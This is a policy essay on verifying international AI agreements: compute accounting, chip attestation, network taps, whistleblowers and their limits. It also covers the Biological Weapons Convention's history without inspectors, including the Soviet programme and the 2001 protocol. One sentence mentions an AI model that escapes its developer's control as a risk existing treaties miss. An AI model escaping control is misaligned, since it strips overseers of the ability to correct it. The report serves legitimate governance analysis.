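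Teague and colleagues studied the seabed, a much-discussed place to hide a data centre. They found that satellites would probably not notice the heat of a working underwater data centre, but that building one would require large shipyards and specialised cable-laying ships, which are easier to track. Maintenance would also be a severe problem, because large training clusters need constant repairs by hand. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely use a disguised or underground site on land.

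Satellite images can also help check sites that companies have announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that official construction timelines did not always match actual progress. But an image of a data centre shows little about what its chips are doing.

### What the chips computed

A registered data centre can still train an undeclared model. To rule this out, a verifier can use compute accounting, in which the owner reports all the work its chips have done and the verifier checks that the total matches their capacity. A site that can complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days has about 690 million chip-hours in that period. If the verifier can account for only 90 percent of them, the other 10 percent is enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Compute accounting therefore works best for training limits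 close to the capacity of the largest sites.

The verifier can check that the reported work is real by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and a computer that both sides trust repeats a random stretch between two copies to see whether it gets nearly the same result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a developer might fake records of work it never did, so the verifier would need further tests.

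Another method is to record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a system in which a device computes a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the data centre and notes the time. The developer keeps the data itself, but must later be able to show that its declared work produces the same fingerprints. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) states that such devices have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

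Similar records could show whether a developer has swapped the model after a test:

1. During the test, the chip attests to the fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. When customers or staff use the model, the chips that run it attest to the fingerprint of the weights they have loaded.
3. The verifier compares the two, and repeats a random sample of recorded requests on the tested model to see whether it gives matching answers.

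*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the model in the same kind of protected area of a chip during testing and in use. But any retraining, however harmless, changes the fingerprint of the model's weights, so a developer that updates its model every week would need either weekly tests or a rule on which changes matter. Matching weights also do not prove that the model in use has the same tools and instructions as in the test.

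The comparison covers only the machines the verifier knows about. One approach Scher and Thiergart consider promising is to use strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre, and to monitor that data centre closely. The weights could not then be published, so this approach is of little use for open models.

Testers can check a model on sale without new technology by buying access and asking the test questions again. Baker and colleagues point out that this reveals nothing about private uses, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a different model.

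### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions: did the declared work take place as described, did it follow the rules, did known data centres also do other work, and do hidden chips exist? They describe six layers of methods, each of which could in principle answer all four.

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
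| Security features in AI chips | Code and data, as the chip itself records them | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken similar features | Develop and test secure designs, and perhaps replace millions of chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Incomplete coverage and encrypted traffic | Build the taps, the software to interpret the data, and jointly secured computers |
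| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signs of activity | Large margins of error | Build sensors and sealed enclosures, and learn how much power each kind of work needs |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | A small and loyal team may say nothing | Set up protection, rewards and regular private contact with verifiers |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Some people lie well | Agree on who may ask what |
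| National intelligence | What spies, intercepted signals and hacking turn up | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Little, since the agencies exist |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement rather than as one of the layers, because a state can hide a data centre from view. To hide it, though, the state may have to involve more people who could reveal it.

They call the layers "largely independent", and the safety of the combination depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose each layer had an even chance of catching a violation. If all six were independent, a violator would escape detection about 1.6 percent of the time. But a violator who used a small, carefully chosen team would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign spying all at once, and taps and sensors both rely on trusted computers to analyse their data. If the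 three layers that depend on people succeeded or failed together, and so did taps and sensors, the chance of escape would rise to one in eight. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the number of layers alone is a poor measure of safety.

The layers also support one another. A government that wanted to tamper with chips would need engineers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They expected AI to reduce the number of people involved, which has begun to look realistic now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. If a few dozen people could one day run a frontier project, the easiest methods to introduce would lose much of their value.

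### How soon it could work

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought countries could start inspecting data centres immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras. A type of secure processor that attaches to existing chips and monitors them could take less than two years to design and test. Most of the other methods needed years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argued that more intrusive access could often replace missing technology.

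In an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected that states might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock. Baker and colleagues gave no date in their paper from the same month. They thought methods relying on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until much more research had been done.

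The three reports disagree about how useful chips already on the market would be. Harack and colleagues think the confidential-computing features in some leading AI chips could allow quick progress. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break these features, and Scher and Thiergart doubt the features would withstand a well-resourced state. The more cautious view seems better founded, because Baker and colleagues cite a long record of broken security features in commercial chips, and a government would have far more to spend than the researchers who broke them.

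All three sources describe verification as achievable if governments want it enough, but they are not fully independent. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and Baker's.

Work from 2026 supports the view that methods for tracking chips will be ready well before methods for detailed monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald expect several location methods to be usable within about a year, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that there are no working prototypes of meters inside the chips. Even a one-year programme takes longer than the average American lead over China, which is seven months. Governments that wait for a crisis before starting may therefore have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies.

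### Dispersed computing, better algorithms and abuse

A developer could try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over many small sites. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed current legal compute thresholds this way, though at a higher cost than in one large data centre. The results for large models are an extrapolation, because the largest published run of this type used about 1/200 of the compute in the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold. Rahman expects the techniques to improve.

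Rahman proposes tracking chips, since dispersed training is less efficient and needs more of them. Rahman would also require the registration of clusters with a lot of memory, not only those with high computing speed. Rahman thinks these measures, combined with whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work, would make dispersed training detectable again. The Oxford report assumed from the start that dispersed training would work with little loss, and still considered its plan feasible. But that plan depends on cooperation from the state under inspection, so its feasibility is little reassurance if that state has not joined.

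Algorithmic progress is harder to deal with because, as a given ability takes less compute, the body has to lower its threshold and cover many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that finding hidden capacity will become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does.

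Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They think verification should follow the frontier, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If the defences take longer, states could also limit chip production. Following the frontier is a reasonable aim for a body that wants warning and time. A permanent ban on some level of ability would require a system that becomes more intrusive every year.

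Monitoring could also do harm. Network taps might be used for spying, a chip that can't run without a licence gives whoever issues the licences the power to shut down another country's AI, and a register of data centres gives an attacker a list of targets. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips, have both sides examine every device, and require several parties to approve any shutdown. They also advise against developing better lie detectors, although these would make interviews more reliable. They respond to the danger of attack by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

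These safeguards are sensible but depend on governments continuing to respect them. A state worried about shutdowns would do better to accept equipment that can only observe, even if that slows enforcement.

### What still works against an outside state

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts verification methods by the cooperation they require. National technical means need little or no access to the suspected country, other methods need its approval, and a last group depends on rules about advanced hardware.

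| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | Use against an outside state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Can find large sites |
| National intelligence | None | Could find hidden sites and reveal their purpose, but may fail |
| Tests of products on sale | The seller's | Covers released models only |
| Sales records | The supplier and its government | Covers chips bought from member countries |
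| Location signals | The chipmaker, and an owner who keeps the chips online | Covers exported chips with the feature |
| Flights over sites, electricity records | The host state | None without permission |
| Inspections and formal interviews | The host state | None without permission |
| Taps, sensors and attested records | The host state and the developer | None without permission |

The remaining methods could reveal that an outside state is building something large, but they are much worse at showing what it trains there and cannot prove that it has stopped. Harack and colleagues similarly consider unilateral methods in general useful for understanding a rival's activities in broad terms and for checking its declarations. The second use doesn't apply to an outside state, because it makes no declarations.

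A state outside the body has also made no promise not to hide its activities from monitoring. The parties to the 1963 nuclear test ban accepted no inspectors and relied on their own monitoring, known as national technical means. Later American-Soviet treaties forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding what it had promised to limit. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, examined a set of treaties and found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral agreements. A global treaty with such clauses would be new, and it would not bind a country that stayed out.

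A testing body would have no spies of its own, so it would depend on what members chose to tell it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. If the United States joined and China did not, the body could draw on American intelligence, but other members might be unable to check it before deciding whether an alarm was justified. Sales records would help track chips that China imports, but not those that companies such as Huawei design and sell at home. If many imported chips suddenly stopped reporting their location, that would itself be a warning.

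Members can inspect any data centre on their own territory, including those run by companies from outside states. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives data on 775 data centres outside the United States, including each operator's nationality. Data of this kind could show members which data centres they already have the legal power to inspect.

If the United States stayed outside, members would lose American intelligence and most of the supply-chain evidence. Nvidia and one of the three main memory makers are American. The other two memory makers are South Korean, and neither South Korea nor Taiwan has signed the September Call or the Paris declaration. Of the key suppliers that Koopmanschap and Barten name, only ASML is based in a country that has signed, so the current signatories could track sales of lithography machines much more easily than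 sales of chips. Members would still know about most large American data centres, because companies announce them and they are visible in satellite images, but would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what was running inside.

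## How the Biological Weapons Convention came to have no inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the nearest existing model for a global rule on a technology that spreads easily and has mostly peaceful uses. It bans an entire class of weapons, and its 189 member states include the United States, China and Russia, but nobody is responsible for checking whether they comply. The governments that wrote it left out inspections, and members have been trying to add them since 1991.

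### What members promised

*The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), an introduction by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the full text of the treaty, which has only 15 articles. In Article I, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Members make the same promise about weapons and equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

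The Convention's ban depends on what something is for, a rule called the general purpose criterion. Article I lists no germs, so it does not go out of date. It covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes methods nobody had thought of in 1972. American researchers have used AI to design new viruses, and CEPA reports that this led to more calls for an international agreement. Those viruses attack only bacteria, but a government that made one for hostile use would already be breaking Article I.

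Inspecting a germ rarely shows whether it is legal. Anthrax bacteria are allowed in a vaccine laboratory but illegal if the staff there are using them to develop a weapon. Quantity gives a clue in extreme cases, since no vaccine programme needs tonnes of dried spores, but the treaty sets no numerical limits. A defence laboratory may also grow a dangerous strain to test masks and vaccines against it. Article I does not mention research, so it leaves open where permitted research ends and forbidden development begins.

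The other articles give members few ways to find out what the rest are doing. The text provides for no declarations, inspections or agency. Members had nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use, but did not have to let anyone watch. Each must prohibit the weapons on its own territory. Members can consult one another about problems, and any of them can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members, all parties to the Convention, have vetoes.

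### Why they left out inspections

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but several states reserved the right to retaliate with them. After the Second World War, disarmament negotiators discussed both kinds of weapon together and made little progress for many years. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first.

British officials did not think verification was technically possible. Breweries, vaccine plants and weapons plants all grow microbes in tanks, and according to CEPA, early efforts considered restrictions on breweries. Britain did want the UN to investigate accusations that a state had used biological weapons, but the negotiators dropped this from the final text. The Soviet Union had long opposed foreign inspectors on its territory. In March 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, and that August it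 and the United States presented identical drafts.

The United States could accept a treaty without inspections because it had already given up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, citing the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (quoted in Patrick and Barton, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, 2024). His administration also saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore gave up nothing it still wanted by joining the treaty, even if it could not verify other states' promises. Armies took chemical weapons more seriously, and the treaty banning them, which came only in 1993, does have inspectors.

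### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. It already had a biological weapons programme, which it expanded after signing. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat alongside the defence ministry's own laboratories. Biopreparat openly made vaccines and medicines while secretly developing weapons. By the usual estimates, the whole programme employed around 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its height in the 1980s. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who once ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, said it could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime year.

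The treaty's procedures exposed none of this. An anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but the Soviet government blamed it on bad meat. Western governments got their first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme more fully. That year, President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

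British and American experts visited several Soviet sites in 1991, but their hosts denied having a biological weapons programme and kept them out of some rooms. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to further visits, which stopped within a few years, before the British and American experts had seen Russia's military laboratories. Patrick and Barton report that the US government still believes Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme.

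This history should lower expectations of whistleblowers, on whom several plans for verifying AI agreements rely. Pasechnik defected about 16 years after the founding of Biopreparat. If 60,000 people had worked in the programme throughout, that would be one defector of his rank in 960,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would produce one about every thousand years. The true Soviet rate was higher, because the workforce took years to grow and many employees knew only the cover story. AI engineers can also travel, change employers and publish much more freely than Soviet microbiologists could, but a government could take away some of those freedoms by putting a laboratory under military secrecy.

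### Reports that nobody checks

In 1986 members agreed to exchange information every year through measures called confidence-building measures. Each member is supposed to report by 15 April on its high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Members are also supposed to encourage scientists to publish their results. They expanded the forms in 1991 and trimmed them in 2011. Gene editing has become routine since then, but a United Nations transcript of a session in August 2025 records no further changes to the forms.

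Many members do not file reports. The record for a single year was 113, according to a 2025 background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit. By 12 September 2025, 108 members, or 57 percent, had filed for that year, and the unit expected a new record. Participation has risen slowly but is still poor for a form that asks for little and has existed for almost forty years.

Filing a report is also weak evidence that a member is complying. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, while its biological weapons programme was running. The reports are more useful as a baseline, because a member that leaves a laboratory off its form has to explain the omission if somebody later finds the laboratory.

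The Convention's only staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, which collects the reports. Members created the unit in 2006, 31 years after the treaty came into force, and in 2022 decided to enlarge it from three posts to four. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five staff members and an intern. They organise meetings, run a database of offers of help and circulate the reports, but have no mandate to question a report's contents.

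The Convention's annual budget is just over $2.1 million, and almost two thirds of the members pay less than $1,000 a year. The lowest estimate for running servers that check the location of AI chips is higher, at $2.5 million a year.

### VEREX and the draft protocol

The first serious attempt to add verification began in 1991, when members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible methods from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some could work from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, comparing declarations and taking satellite or aerial images. Others required access to a site, such as interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations of staff and continuous monitoring by instruments or people.

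For each measure, the experts considered what it could reveal, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets. They found that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but thought some combinations could be useful. Researchers on AI verification have reached a similar conclusion about combining chips, sensors, informants and spies.

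A special conference in 1994 then created a negotiating group, which held 24 sessions in Geneva from 1995 to 2001. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001. It would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors and the following main duties:

- **Declarations.** Members would report their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other work with dangerous germs.
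- **Visits.** Inspectors would go to declared sites chosen at random, after giving notice, to see whether the declarations were accurate.
- **Clarification.** A member could question a doubtful or missing declaration, and a visit might follow if the answers did not help.
- **Investigations.** A member could ask for a short-notice investigation of a suspected weapons site or a suspicious outbreak, and the organisation's executive council would have a say in whether it went ahead.

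Hosts could have protected secrets during visits, for instance by covering equipment or refusing to open certain files, as long as they tried to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

### The American refusal

In July 2001, the new Bush administration rejected the draft verification protocol and said that further revision could not save it. At the review conference that winter, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The delegates could not agree and suspended the conference for a year, and the protocol negotiations never resumed.

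The United States argued that the protocol would catch few violators and place a heavy burden on honest states. A government with a secret weapons laboratory would not declare it, so random visits would never reach it. At a declared site, staff could clean up any weapons work before inspectors arrived, and the remaining equipment would look like that of any vaccine plant. A clean report might then make a state that was breaking the treaty appear to be complying with it.

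The United States also had the most to expose, because it had the largest biotechnology industry and the largest biodefence programme. Even a swab from a drug company's tank could be a serious loss, because a few cells of a valuable production strain are enough to grow more of it. Visits to biodefence laboratories might show a rival which diseases American troops had no protection against.

Supporters of the protocol, including most of Washington's European allies, answered that it was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, not to find every hidden laboratory. Once members had to declare their high-security laboratories, an undeclared one would be a violation in itself, without any need to prove what its staff intended. Chemical companies had accepted inspectors under the 1993 treaty without losing trade secrets on a large scale. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had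 pushed for weaker visits during the talks, and that the United States then rejected the result for being weak.

Each side was partly right. Visits are a poor way to search for cheats, as the Americans argued, but they could be a good way to follow up a tip. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that one in 500 declared sites hides weapons work, and that a visit raises an alarm at half of the sites that do and 2 percent of those that don't. Visits to all 500 would produce about ten false alarms and, on average, half a true one, so only about 5 percent of alarms would be right. If inspectors instead visited only sites where a defector or an intelligence service had already given good grounds for suspicion, and one in five of those sites hid weapons work, 86 percent of alarms would be right.

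The Soviet case supports the protocol on this point. Biopreparat's institutes were large and needed high-security laboratories, so Moscow would have had to declare them or risk hiding them. After Pasechnik's defection, members would also have had a legal procedure for demanding access, whereas Britain and the United States had to rely on private pressure. But the experts who visited in 1991 left suspicious and without proof, and inspections under a protocol that let hosts restrict access might have ended the same way.

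The American argument is stronger for small sites. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether others could do the same unnoticed, and apparently they could. The project also illustrated the worry about exposing biodefence work, since an inspector who found such a plant in another country would have taken it for a violation.

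On balance, the protocol looks worth having if the main fear was another state weapons program like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, but much less useful against a small group working in a rented building. The United States offered no alternative of comparable scope, so members have had no protection of either kind since.

### The working group and the AI proposal

For two decades members discussed improvements without a mandate to negotiate on verification. In 2022 they created a working group on seven subjects, including confidence-building, compliance and verification, and national laws. It meets for 15 days a year and decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

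The group missed its first target of finishing by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) records that the December session ended without a final report. The next session, in February 2026, also produced only a procedural report. The annual meeting of all members, which 119 delegations attended in December 2025, lasted one day instead of three. According to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), Russia raised procedural objections for the third year running, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave it explicit support.

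By late August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure overstates how close they were to success, because the agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and delegates refused in the formal meeting to confirm some passages they had accepted in private. They had also put off the hardest subjects, such as trade sanctions and the role of consensus in the bodies the report would create. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification, and resisted letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer members.

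The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before members review the Convention in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that the whole process might collapse without an agreement. Even full agreement would not bring inspectors. The draft would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, but after four years of talks, it would leave a further working group to discuss what verification might look like. The scientific advice could be useful sooner than any verification.

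President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Few people had expected an American president to raise verification at all after the refusal of 2001. Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

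The details that followed fell short of the announcement. On 15 December the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva called *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the idea. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification measures only in the last paragraph of his speech and did not link them to AI. The American delegation had submitted no working paper on the proposal to the working group that month, and the speakers at the event avoided questions about how to make sure such a system worked.

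AI could still be of some help. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could improve how they collect and compare information. A model that checked every annual report against scientific papers, purchase records and satellite pictures might detect a laboratory that a state had left out. By the earlier calculation, such a tip would make a visit worthwhile, but the convention still has no inspectors to send. Members would also have to trust whoever built the model, and Russia or China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American one.

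Fluegel agrees that AI cannot fill the gap alone, and thinks diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening, for example by inviting the United States to give poorer members AI tools for their reports and for medical research. The advice was sensible, but Fluegel was already warning in December 2025 that the momentum was fading. The questions the United States raised in August about legally binding measures suggest that the speech has not changed its position much.

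### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Convention's troubles come partly from biology and partly from choices that governments made. The biological part applies to AI only to some extent.

| | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful uses | The same tanks make vaccines and weapons | The same model helps defenders and attackers |
| Commercial secrets | Production strains and methods | Model weights and training methods |
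| People needed | Tens of thousands for the Soviet programme, perhaps a dozen for a small plant | Around a thousand named contributors to a leading model in 2023, and probably fewer in future |
| Copying | Microbes multiply, and genetic sequences are data | Weights and algorithms are files |
| Key equipment | Ordinary, from many suppliers | Advanced chips, from a few suppliers |
| Leading developers | Laboratories and firms in many countries | A handful of firms, mostly American and Chinese |
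| Legal position | A ban since 1975 | No agreed ban |

Fluegel reports that some experts on the Convention increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell a medical project from a covert weapons project. That problem comes from combining dual-use technology with a ban based on purpose. If an AI agreement limited the size of training runs, inspectors would measure the runs and would not have to guess at anyone's intentions. But a ban on building AI for hostile purposes would have the same weakness as Article I, probably to a greater degree, since a hospital and an army can use the same model on the same day.

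Commercial secrets are at least as great an obstacle to AI inspections as they were to biological inspections in 2001. A thief who copies a model's weights, like one who steals a microbe, gets most of what the owner spent years developing. AI companies may one day be better protected than drug companies, because a sealed computer could test a model and release only the score, whereas inspectors who take a biological sample have the sample itself.

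The most important difference between AI and biology is that AI needs chips, which are far easier to count than the nutrients used to grow microbes and come from far fewer factories. Even in biology, inspectors have had some success by counting supplies. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, as these nutrients are called, and that its hospitals could have used only a fraction of it. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. The inspectors had unusual powers, because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had ordered it to cooperate, but their method was much like the proposals for tracking chips.

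This advantage will not last for any given level of ability. As algorithms improve, training a model to that level takes less hardware, until satellites may miss the project. Once somebody publishes the model's weights, others can use it without training their own. Inspectors can therefore borrow methods from nuclear arms control, which counts scarce material, to verify frontier models, but older abilities gradually become as hard to control as biological weapons. A testing body that wanted to stop those abilities from spreading would have the same problem as the Convention within a few years.

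A testing body would also benefit from the small number of leading AI firms. It could begin with fewer than ten companies, whereas the draft protocol would have sent inspectors to laboratories in dozens of countries. But each country's absence would matter more. A biological regime without one large country would still have covered most of the world's laboratories, while an AI regime without the United States would miss most frontier AI development.

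CEPA's James Lewis sees the lack of an agreed ban as a reason to go more slowly. He argues that AI is not a weapon, that calls for an international agreement on it are premature, and that governments should amend existing treaties to deal with its dangers. His argument has some merit for biology, because Article IV of the Convention already obliges each member to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. This duty binds the United States, China and Russia today, and a government could cite it as grounds for testing whether models give real help to someone who wants to build such a weapon. But the Convention does not cover a model that attacks computer networks or escapes its developer's control.

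There is also some evidence that a ban can work without inspectors. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that biological weapons have not spread as many people feared, and gives the Convention much of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, because most armies had little use for such weapons. That was also why governments could accept an unverified treaty in 1972. But governments see frontier AI as a source of wealth and military power, so an unverified promise to hold it back would probably be less effective than the Convention has been.

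The Convention also suggests that getting every major power to join does not guarantee verification. The United States and Russia were both members when the United States rejected the protocol and Russia cut short the annual meetings. They could do this because the members had chosen to decide by consensus. A rival outside a testing body cannot stop the members from agreeing on rules for themselves, though it can refuse to cooperate.

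The treaty text is more flexible than this practice. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect for the members that accept it once a majority has accepted it. In principle, 95 of the 189 members could therefore introduce inspections among themselves without the consent of the United States or Russia. But few of the states they inspected would be suspected of violating the treaty.

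## How accusations of cheating are handled

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but its members can accuse one another of cheating. The Convention is clear about who may complain, but not about who gathers the evidence, judges it and acts on the judgement. In its first 47 years, members formally used its procedures in two disputes, and neither ended in a finding.

### Consultation and complaint

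Article V requires members to consult one another, which they can do directly or through the United Nations. In 1991 they added a formal consultative meeting, which any member can request and all can attend. The meeting decides by consensus, so it can find a violation only if the accused state agrees.

Under Article VI, a complaint to the UN Security Council should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The Council may then open an investigation, and all the treaty's members have promised to cooperate with it. The article leaves open who would investigate, how they would get into a site and how strong the evidence must be. A UN disarmament official told the Council in 2022 that the treaty's members had never worked out a procedure, according to The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*.

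A substantive resolution needs nine of the UN Security Council's 15 votes and no veto. One proposal in the original negotiations would have had the five permanent members give up their veto over such investigations, but it failed. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, and this rule probably covers a vote to investigate. But Council members have mostly ignored the rule since the UN's early years, so a complaint against a permanent member or its close ally has little chance of success.

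### How scientists settled the Sverdlovsk case

An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979 killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union blamed bad meat, but American agencies believed that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed the American intelligence, at first doubted there had been a leak. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, most of the sources were second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had seen nothing unusual.

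After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson's team could interview victims' families in the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther south along the same line. The zone was parallel to the wind, which had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not explain this alignment, so the team concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from the laboratory.

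The study settled the cause of the outbreak, but only 15 years later, and only because a new government let foreigners in. It could not prove by itself that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because a laboratory that tests vaccines can leak too. Proof of a weapons programme came from defectors and President Yeltsin's admission.

### Why the visits to Russia stopped

Britain and the United States never took the Soviet biological weapons programme to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. They pressed for visits instead and reached a formal agreement with Russia in September 1992. According to the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel", and recordings. Comparable visits to American and British sites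 would follow. The three governments left visits to military laboratories, the most suspicious sites, to a working group.

British and American experts visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. They were entitled to only four sites, so they argued with the Russians about what counted as one site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, and the Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up other sites. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors found signs of past weapons work, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and rooms for weapons-filling lines. These signs supported the defectors' accounts of the Soviet period but did not show whether Russia was continuing the work.

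The Russians then made their return visits. In February 1994 they went to two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer and to an American animal disease laboratory, and in March to a company in Liverpool that had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The American drug industry remembered the episode, and its hostility contributed to the US rejection of the verification protocol in 2001.

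In 1994 Britain, the United States and Russia negotiated rules for future visits, including a limit of two days per site. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and its account of its old programme fell well short of what the other two expected. Britain and the United States had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed. The process ended in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state and got no reply.

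The visits failed partly because the accusers were also the inspectors. Russia could answer each suspicion with one of its own, and no neutral party could rule on what counted as a site or whether an explanation was adequate. The visitors' reports stayed classified, so other members of the Convention could not judge the case either.

### Cuba's complaint

In April 1997 Cuba formally accused the United States of biological warfare. *Treaties are like Roses* (Zanders, 2022) recounts that about five months earlier Cuba had noticed an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-destroying insect, and blamed an American aircraft that had flown over the island with permission. Cuba asked for a consultative meeting, the first under Article V, and 75 member states attended in Geneva from 25 to 27 August.

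According to a news report kept by FAS, the chairman, the British diplomat Ian Soutar, said that the aircraft had crossed Cuba on its way to Colombia and that the infestation was real, but that the meeting had established no causal link between them. The infestation could also have had an innocent cause. An American entomologist told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that the insect was widespread in the Caribbean and often reached new areas on plants, or even in hurricanes.

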